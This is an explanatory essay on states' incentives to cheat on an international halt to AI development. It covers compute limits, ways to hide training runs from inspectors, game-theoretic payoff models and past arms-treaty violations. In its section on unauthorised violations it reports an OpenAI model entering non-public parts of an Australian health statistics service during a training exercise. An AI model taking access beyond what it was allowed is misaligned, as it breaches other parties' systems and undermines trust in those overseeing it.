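# Incentives to Cheat on an International Halt to AI Development, and How They Shape Verification

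## What a halt would forbid and what counts as cheating

An international halt to AI development is an agreement between states to stop developing AI systems beyond a stated limit, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted proposals, mostly because they fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it. The limit would apply to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached.

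A state could sign an agreement to halt AI development, then continue in secret while its rivals stopped. Its incentive to cheat would depend on what it could gain, how likely other states were to find out, how soon, and how they would respond. No state is known to have faced this choice over AI, so the evidence comes from formal models, expert estimates, draft agreements and the record of earlier arms treaties, which are not equally reliable.

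### Why the proposals count chips

Developers train a frontier model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data on thousands of specialised chips, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. Training needs chips, algorithms, data and skilled people, and most of these are hard to track. One researcher can explain an algorithm to another in conversation, and anyone can copy data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, but it is hard to tell from outside when a researcher switches from a permitted topic to a forbidden one. Chips are easier to track because they are expensive physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and a frontier project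 needs thousands of them drawing power.

Two units recur in every proposal. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, and it lets inspectors add up stocks of different chips. The two are connected by a simple product:

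$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of chips, $r$ the peak speed of each chip, $u$ the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and $t$ the time in seconds. An H100 peaks at about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that, each chip contributes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in 90 days.

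### The MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. Their November 2025 draft is the stricter of the two proposals used here as reference cases. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states and would be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would prohibit any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". It would have to approve and monitor runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

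A second rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP by the formula above, but only 18 days to reach $10^{22}$. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve both times. The chip rule therefore makes the prohibited runs impractical on a small unmonitored cluster, but it doesn't stop the cluster's owner from doing a medium-sized run without asking.

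The Strict Threshold is low enough that some existing models exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By the same formula, about 320 H100s could reach the threshold in 90 days, and those chips would cost about $10 million at the 2025 price. A run a hundred times larger would take about 32,000 chips in the same time. A state that secretly trained another DeepSeek-R1 would break the agreement but gain very little, since anyone can download the original. Other states have most reason to fear breakout, a violation in which the violator gets far enough ahead, before others respond, to gain a lasting advantage.

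The proposal sets the number low partly because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and partly because algorithms improve. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a halt, after three years a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could achieve what had taken $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the start. To restrict capability to the same degree, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed by more than the trend predicts. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced it 7.2-fold on its own.

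For this reason the draft also restricts research. It would ban work that advances general AI capability or undermines verification, but leave room for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Developers could use only approved methods in the medium-sized runs that remain legal, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would be evidence of forbidden research. The restrictions would last until certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The authors think this could take decades.

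The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify because it covers what people think about and tell each other, while the chip rules cover things that inspectors can find and count. But the paper's own arithmetic suggests that the chip rules would weaken within a few years without the research ban.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, published a more permissive proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a detailed scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They audit data centres, keep AI capabilities below a ceiling that they raise together, and pause at a later stage.

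The MIRI draft forbids a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP until the restrictions lift. Under Plan A the ceiling moves, so the same system might be illegal one year and legal the next, and a state would cheat by building it ahead of schedule. Capability is also harder to observe than compute, because inspectors can count chips but have to test systems to learn what they can do.

The two proposals differ over research too. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but a critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted it as requiring that ideas be "totally transparent to the public". The critic argued instead for secrecy, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. A defender of the plan replied that such limits on speech would probably damage the public's ability to judge AI risks. Another participant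 raised a possible route to cheating. If Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories and someone there discovered an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would have it, nobody else would, and either could run it in secret. Publishing the algorithm would instead give it to everyone. Neither policy makes an efficient algorithm safe once it exists, which is why the MIRI proposal aims to prevent the discovery.

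### Four ways for a halt to break down

Cheating means secretly breaking the agreement while claiming to keep it. The simplest form is a covert project, in which a state carries out or tolerates hidden AI development that the halt forbids. For example, a government might divert several thousand chips before inspectors make their first count and use them to train a model at a military site. Those chips are undeclared compute, meaning chips and data centres that the state has not reported to inspectors, and their number limits how far the project can get.

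Cheating can also happen inside a data centre that the state has declared. The MIRI draft lets existing AI systems keep serving users, so inspectors have to distinguish inference (running a finished model) from training a new one. An operator might hide a forbidden training run among ordinary inference jobs. Or a laboratory might get approval for a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP and use it to try out a banned algorithm. In both cases the inspectors know where every chip is, but they have difficulty finding out what the chips are computing.

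In an unauthorised violation, a company or agency breaks the rules without its government's approval. The government isn't cheating, but it has to convince others of that. AI incidents have already raised a similar problem. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if such an incident involved American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. A government also has to learn of an incident before it can explain it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology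 policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Under a halt, a government that discovered a violation by one of its companies and let it continue would be tolerating a covert project, so its response would matter as much as who started the violation.

Open withdrawal, in which a state announces that it is leaving and resumes development, differs from cheating because it deceives nobody. Scher and colleagues concede that methods for detecting covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. Against those they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if these fail, other action to disrupt the project. But a state that never intended to cheat might still withdraw because it suspected that others were cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh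 the risk of somebody else's covert project against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing, for example by recording the electricity use of a declared data centre. Verification means judging from monitoring and other evidence whether a party is keeping the agreement. Inspectors might compare the electricity record with the operator's logs and conclude that somebody ran a large training job. Enforcement means responding to a violation, for example with sanctions. A regime can be good at one of these and useless at another. Excellent meters don't help if the inspectors can't agree on what the readings mean, and a correct finding of a violation does little if the other parties won't act on it. They also have to act within the response window,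 which is the time between the start of a violation and the point after which a response comes too late.

Verification provides both deterrence, which makes cheating a worse bet than compliance, and assurance, which gives a compliant state enough confidence that the others are complying too. Which matters more depends on the parties' preferences. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and defects only from fear that the other will, so assurance might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Evidence that one side is complying then only makes cheating safer for the other. Scher and colleagues expect suspicion from the start. They argue that if states merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume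 the other was hiding some.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

China and the United States have begun talks on AI, but the talks have not covered a halt. Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two countries held their first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. EconoTimes found that by 17 November neither government had said publicly what would count as an incident or who would staff the channel.

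The American government publicly opposes a slowdown. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations.

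Chinese officials speak more warmly of governance without endorsing a halt. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governance and was willing to keep talking to Washington, Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but neither Xi nor Guo spoke of slowing development.

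Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. That date comes from a single report, and whether the round took place is unconfirmed.

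Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". MIRI researchers also wrote that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. They suggested building up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. A working incident channel would be a small example of such a measure.

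## What a state could gain by cheating, and what holds it back

Developing AI in secret would be expensive, and if a government were caught, its rivals would probably stop holding back their own AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that some parties may still see a strategic benefit in violating an agreement. They assume the cheaters to worry about are states with large resources. The size of the benefit depends partly on what advanced AI can do. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so for now the benefit depends more on what a state's leaders believe such a system could do.

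### Motives for cheating

The most ambitious motive is dominance. Some writers claim that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as a state's ability to get its preferred outcomes through every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The advantage might come from new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or very persuasive influence operations. A halt would make it easier to win in one respect, because the states that complied would have stopped advancing the frontier.

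A state might also cheat for much less than dominance. If it secretly trained a model that sped up its drug research or cyber operations, it would keep most of the benefit. If it lost control of the model, people in every country would be at risk. The state would suffer from a catastrophe too, but it has no selfish reason to count anyone else's losses. A violation can therefore be worthwhile for one state even if it leaves the world much worse off.

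Some states might cheat as insurance rather than to gain an advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the United States is about to be able to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It builds, because that is the smaller risk. By the same comparison, it would hold back if evidence brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent. A state with more faith in its own engineers would need stronger evidence. If it put its own chance of losing control at 2 per cent, it would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

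A government that doesn't believe in the danger has even less reason not to cheat. It might still sign, under diplomatic pressure or to slow its rivals. The average opinion among governments is therefore a poor guide to the risk of cheating, because if twenty governments are frightened and one isn't, that one has the most reason to cheat.

Pressure to cheat can also come from inside the state. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Under a halt, companies that had bought chips to earn a share of that could no longer use them to train better models. Security agencies may have their own reasons to continue. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan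 Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. An agency that agreed could press for a small secret programme and describe it as research into what rivals might do.

Officials who sign a halt agreement in good faith may also leave office, or change their minds once dominance looks attainable. Patell and Guest discuss this problem with American promises not to abuse an AI advantage, but it applies equally to a promise to halt.

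### How much a breakout would win

To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could do this. He considers two ways a state might try.

One possible gain from cheating is the ability to launch a disarming first strike. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could also add decoys. Fearon thinks that even a superintelligent system couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success, because there would be no real data.

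The other is a near-perfect defence. The attacker would have to stop every warhead, and missiles are only one way to deliver them. A state that lost confidence in its missiles could smuggle small devices into the other country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

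Fearon also doubts that economic growth from AI would translate into conquest. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a much larger arsenal but has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme. If AI made the American economy several times larger, that relationship would stay much the same.

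The remaining gains are smaller but still substantial. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state take territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't regard as vital. It could also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare might greatly strengthen conventional operations for a time. States without nuclear weapons would have less protection against any of this. But fielding a new kind of drone swarm still requires factories, trained operators and many decisions by large organisations. Even if a covert project produced brilliant designs, the state would therefore need a build-up that rivals might notice.

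Fearon's argument is strongest against the claim that an advantage would be total. It is weaker on timing, because a defender needs time to adopt countermeasures, and he acknowledges that politics and bureaucracy could delay their adoption. He also sets aside the possibility of AI controlling people's minds, and says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. His argument is therefore a reason to expect a smaller gain from cheating, but not a smaller loss if the violator's system escaped control.

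Whether a state will cheat, though, depends less on how much it would actually gain than on how much it believes is at stake. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, fear that a rival could soon launch one could lead a state to act. Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive advantage is achievable, but they expect other governments to worry about it. They cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the private company Google DeepMind, as evidence of American state power. A promise not to abuse the advantage might not reassure other governments, since a state's behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave with far more power.

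Doubt that AI could give a state a decisive advantage weakens the motive to cheat for dominance more than the motive to cheat as insurance against a rival. A government that thinks such an advantage is impossible can still worry that its rival believes in it and is developing AI in secret.

### The argument that nobody should want to win

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, and that states understand what it could do and care above all about their own survival. The case for the United States racing depends on both assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman try to show that the same assumptions make racing self-defeating.

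The danger of war could hold a state back from cheating. If superintelligence would put every other state at its owner's mercy, other nuclear powers would have reason to sabotage or attack any project that came close to building it. Gaining a decisive advantage would also require very fast progress, because slow progress would give others time to catch up. That would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a system that could defeat every army would endanger its makers too if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in command could overpower their own country's institutions.

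Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it alone builds, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other builds. (Their table prints the two lopsided outcomes in an unusual order, but only this reading fits the text.) This is a trust dilemma with two equilibria, because neither state gains by changing its choice alone when both hold back or when both race. Verification would help them reach mutual restraint, the better of the two.

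Let $q$ be the probability that the rival complies. With these payoffs a state should comply if

$$10q > 2q + (1 - q)$$

which holds whenever $q$ is above one-ninth. Katzke and Futerman don't calculate this figure, but it shows why they think verification could be far from perfect and enforcement might hardly be necessary. They offer the payoffs without deriving them, however, so the low threshold is only as good as the assumption that mutual restraint is worth five times as much as winning.

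Two of the three dangers Katzke and Futerman describe may also do little to restrain a covert project. Rivals will attack a project only if they find it, so the fear of war, like any ordinary deterrent, restrains a cheater only to the extent that it expects to be detected. Katzke and Futerman think concealment is unlikely, since even the Manhattan Project leaked. The other danger, the concentration of power at home, might not trouble a ruler who expected to hold that power.

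Loss of control, by contrast, threatens the violator whether or not anyone finds out. Secrecy may even increase the risk. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, warns that competition leads developers to cut corners on safety, and a team hurrying to finish before inspectors arrived would feel similar pressure. Most of the case for a trust dilemma under a halt therefore rests on this danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and in their example a state that puts the probability at 10 per cent still chooses to build.

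### The argument that fearful states would still cheat

Even if every state is frightened of superintelligence, one could still gain by exceeding the halt's limit slightly, a possibility the argument above leaves out because it considers only whether a state builds superintelligence. If states believe AI is very dangerous, they will set a low limit, and a system slightly above that limit would still be fairly safe and give its owner an edge.

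A toy model, with a form chosen for simplicity, makes this precise. Two equal states build amounts of AI capability $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each gains $b$ for every unit it has and a further $a$ for every unit by which it leads. The harm that each expects rises with the square of the total, at a rate set by $k$, which measures how dangerous they believe AI to be. The first state's payoff is

$$u_1 = b x_1 + a(x_1 - x_2) - \tfrac{k}{2}(x_1 + x_2)^2$$

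If the two states must build the same amount, their best common limit is $x^* = b/4k$. If their fear doubles, $k$ doubles and the limit halves. A state that goes slightly over the limit gains $a + b/2$ per unit of excess. This gain doesn't depend on the danger $k$, because the states already chose a lower limit to account for it. The states therefore face a prisoner's dilemma however afraid they are.

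Fear still affects how large a violation a state would choose. Against a compliant rival, the violation with the largest gain exceeds the limit by $(a + b/2)/k$, so doubling $k$ halves both the excess and the total gain from it. Katzke and Futerman could therefore be right that frightened states wouldn't secretly build superintelligence, even if the same states ran experiments somewhat larger than the agreement allowed. Small violations would matter if they added up over several years, or if each side answered the other's with its own. But governments sometimes keep promises when breaking them would serve their narrow interests, and the model has no term for that.

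Published models give different results largely because they start from different assumptions. Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, find that two countries rush when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still rush. But this model assumes that one of the two countries will develop AGI, so they can race carefully or hastily but cannot halt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, and conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds accumulating existential risk.

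*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that the first side to defect gains some advantage, but that an agreement becomes more stable the more it reduces the probability of catastrophe. These models show what follows if governments hold a given belief about how dangerous AI is, but they don't measure the danger itself.

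### Payoffs in Gan's model

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a set of payoffs in which the effect of such beliefs is easy to trace. Each of two countries either pauses its capability research or advances. Before any monitoring or response, the payoffs to one country are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 (mutual restraint) | 0.6 (being cheated) |
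| Country advances | 3.2 (successful cheating) | 1.0 (open race) |

These numbers are illustrative inputs and not estimates. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. They still have a useful structure, because he builds them from separate assumptions about danger, power and cost. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and complete strategic control is worth another 4. Countries share control equally under mutual restraint or in an open race, while a successful cheater takes all of it. The probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

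$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mutual restraint} &= 0.9 \times (1 + 2) - 0.2 = 2.5\\
\text{successful cheating} &= 0.8 \times (1 + 4) - 0.8 = 3.2\\
\text{open race} &= 0.6 \times (1 + 2) - 0.8 = 1.0\\
\text{being cheated} &= 0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 = 0.6
\end{aligned}$$

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating gains a country 0.7 if its rival complies and 0.4 if its rival is cheating too. The 0.7 is 1.8 from taking the other half of control, minus 0.5 for the extra danger and 0.6 for the extra cost. The victim loses 1.9, much more than the violator gains, and almost all of that loss comes from losing its share of control.

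A government that doesn't believe in the danger has more to gain by cheating. If it thinks the probability of catastrophe is zero in every case, its payoffs under the same formulas are 2.8 from mutual restraint and 4.2 from successful cheating, so it gains 1.4 by cheating instead of 0.7. It also gains little from the agreement itself. Its payoff is only 0.6 higher than in an open race, compared with 1.5 in Gan's baseline, and all of that 0.6 comes from saved development costs.

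### When cheating stops paying

Gan keeps the danger from a lone violator at 20 per cent in his main example. The calculations in the rest of this part are not his, but they use his formulas. Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe when only one country advances, and leave his other inputs unchanged. Against a compliant rival, cheating stops paying when

$$5(1 - p) - 0.8 = 2.5$$

which gives $p = 0.34$. Above 34 per cent, a country that is sure of its rival's compliance prefers to comply. It still prefers to race if the rival is racing, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma.

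How sure does it have to be? At $p = 0.40$, successful cheating is worth 2.2 and being cheated 0.4. If the rival complies with probability $q$, complying is better when

$$2.5q + 0.4(1 - q) > 2.2q + 1.0(1 - q)$$

or $0.3q > 0.6(1 - q)$. This holds when $q$ is greater than two-thirds. Just above the 34 per cent threshold the country would need near certainty:

| Risk from a lone violator | Successful cheating | Being cheated | Confidence needed in the rival's compliance |
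|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 0.60 | no level is enough |
| 34% | 2.5 | 0.46 | 100% |
| 37% | 2.35 | 0.43 | 79% |
| 40% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 67% |

The table stops at 40 per cent because Gan puts the danger from two countries advancing at 40 per cent and assumes that one advancing is no more dangerous. Given his other inputs, a state therefore needs at least two-thirds confidence that its rival will comply. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs required only one-ninth. Both games are trust dilemmas, so that label doesn't settle how good verification has to be. In Katzke and Futerman's game, a state complies even when its rival is probably cheating, whereas in Gan's, even odds of compliance are not enough.

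The incentive to cheat also depends on how much a state values complete control. On Fearon's argument, control would be worth less than 4. With the lone violator's risk back at 20 per cent, a state facing a compliant rival does better by complying if control is worth less than 2. That threshold is twice the value of survival, so a government could prefer to comply even if it still placed some value on dominance.

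However, if the prize is small enough, with control worth less than about 2.7, a country that discovers its rival cheating does better to keep pausing than to race. Between 2 and 2.7, the game resembles chicken, in which each side wants to push ahead if it expects the other to give way. A cheater can then hope that its victim will see the violation and decide that a race isn't worth the danger.

Extreme danger can have the same effect, because fear of catastrophe can restrain the victim of a violation as well as the violator. In one of Gan's scenarios, an open race carries an 80 per cent probability of catastrophe. A leader facing that risk would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to resume development isn't credible, and monitoring backed only by that threat can't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research in this scenario, a race becomes survivable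 enough to make the threat credible.

### Leader and follower

Gan's main example divides control equally, but a leader would probably win more than half in an open race. He also considers a 60–40 split. By his formulas, mutual restraint is then worth 2.86 to the leader and 2.14 to the follower, while successful cheating is still worth 3.2 to either. The follower would therefore gain 1.06 by cheating successfully, and the leader only 0.34. A halt that preserves the existing balance of power gives the stronger state more to lose by cheating.

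The leader and the follower can even face different incentives. With this split, the leader no longer gains by cheating once a lone violator's risk passes about 27 per cent. The follower's threshold is about 41 per cent, slightly more than the danger Gan assigns to an open race. If both governments put the risk at 35 per cent, the leader would comply if it were confident enough that the follower would too, but the follower would want to cheat even if it were certain that the leader would comply.

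The follower also has reasons to comply. It has to catch up before it can get ahead, and Gan calculates that its own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. The rest of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these dwindle as the follower closes the gap with a leader that has stopped. In one of his simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, before the follower does. Cheating to get ahead is worth a great deal to the follower only if it can use a temporary lead, for example in a war.

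A leader doesn't have this problem. It already has the best models and can build on them, so every secret advance extends its lead. Its companies probably also have the most revenue at stake and would press hardest for exceptions. The follower might well suspect that the leader signed only to preserve its lead and was still working in secret, which would give the follower a reason to cheat as insurance, as well as to get ahead.

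### When verification has to deter and when it has to reassure

A government needs deterring if it thinks it could control a more powerful AI system and gain a large advantage from it. Assuring it that its rival is complying doesn't help, because in Gan's baseline that knowledge raises the gain from cheating from 0.4 to 0.7. Verification has to make such a government expect that others will discover a violation and respond in a way that removes the gain, though discovery need not be certain.

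A government that believes whoever builds the forbidden system will probably lose control of it already has a reason not to cheat. It mainly needs assurance that its rival will comply too. Inspections can provide this, as can openness beyond what the agreement requires. Penalties help mainly by making the rival's compliance more believable. Governments that also doubt the system would bring dominance may need little assurance or threat of penalties.

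Governments cannot observe each other's beliefs, and public statements don't reveal them reliably, since a state that planned to cheat would also say it feared AI. A government that fears AI therefore has to allow for a rival that doesn't. Its own beliefs may also change. The halt proposed in the drafts is meant to allow time for research that makes AI safer, and if that research succeeds, a secret project will look less dangerous. If the lone violator's risk fell from 40 to 30 per cent and Gan's other inputs stayed the same, the value of successful cheating would rise from 2.2 to 2.7, exceeding the 2.5 from mutual restraint. A state that had needed only assurance would then need to be deterred.

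## How states cheated on past arms treaties

Gan's payoffs are invented, but governments have secretly broken real arms treaties. Four cases show why they cheated and how long it took to catch them: the Soviet Union's biological weapons, a Soviet radar in Siberia, Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and North Korea's hidden plutonium.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed on 10 April 1972 and in force from 26 March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Britain's first draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions. A laboratory could therefore study dangerous germs legally, and the treaty gave no one the right to inspect it.

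In late 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, General Staff officers and military-industry officials. The new work used molecular genetics to make germs that could resist antibiotics, overcome vaccines and escape detection. The leadership's reasons for agreeing to it are less clear.

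The Soviet Union may have cheated because it feared the Americans were cheating too. After the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, a double agent run by American intelligence told the Soviets that the work was continuing in secret. Washington ended this deception by mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception hadn't influenced their decision. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, yet the Soviet programme continued for two decades.

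The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 facilities under three ministries and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Biological Weapons*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, lists fewer institutions but puts the staff at 25,000 to 32,000 at the peak. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for war, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

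An outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in October 1989, over 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the biological weapons programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

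Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who had run it in their posts. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, then let the negotiations over access drag on until they stopped in 1996. Three of the laboratories had still not been opened when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Western governments had more success at the civilian sites, where they got access in return for money to convert the laboratories to peaceful work.

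### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that neither superpower could feel safe enough to strike first. Large radars can direct interceptor missiles, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Siberia.

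Pavel Podvig writes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) that the Soviet government approved the Krasnoyarsk site in September 1979 to fill a gap in its warning network. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction. The cheaper inland site won because the defence minister and the General Staff backed it, according to Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on a book about Kremlin decision-making by two former Soviet arms control experts. Officials planned to call the installation a space-tracking radar, which the treaty permitted inland. That was partly true, since it could also track satellites, but it was the same type as two Soviet early-warning radars.

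The Soviet Union therefore put a major treaty at risk to save money on a building site, not to gain dominance. Podvig doesn't think the gap was a serious military problem, because the only American missiles that could have exploited it were poorly suited to a disarming strike.

An American satellite photographed the Soviet radar at Abalakovo in July 1983. One of its two main buildings was going to be 86 metres high and 95 metres long, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) compared it with similar radars whose construction analysts had followed from an early stage, and estimated that builders had been at work for two to two and a half years.

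The analysts also concluded from the radar's shape that it was for early warning. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while the radars that managed Moscow's missile defences leaned at 25. In public, however, American officials stressed that it could manage a nationwide missile defence. The radar broke the treaty either way, but a missile-defence role suggested that the Soviet Union was preparing for a breakout.

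American officials disagreed over how to respond. Some in the Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations", while the arms control agency wanted old violations resolved before any new agreement. In August 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the Soviets levelled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Construction stopped that October. Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and in September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar.

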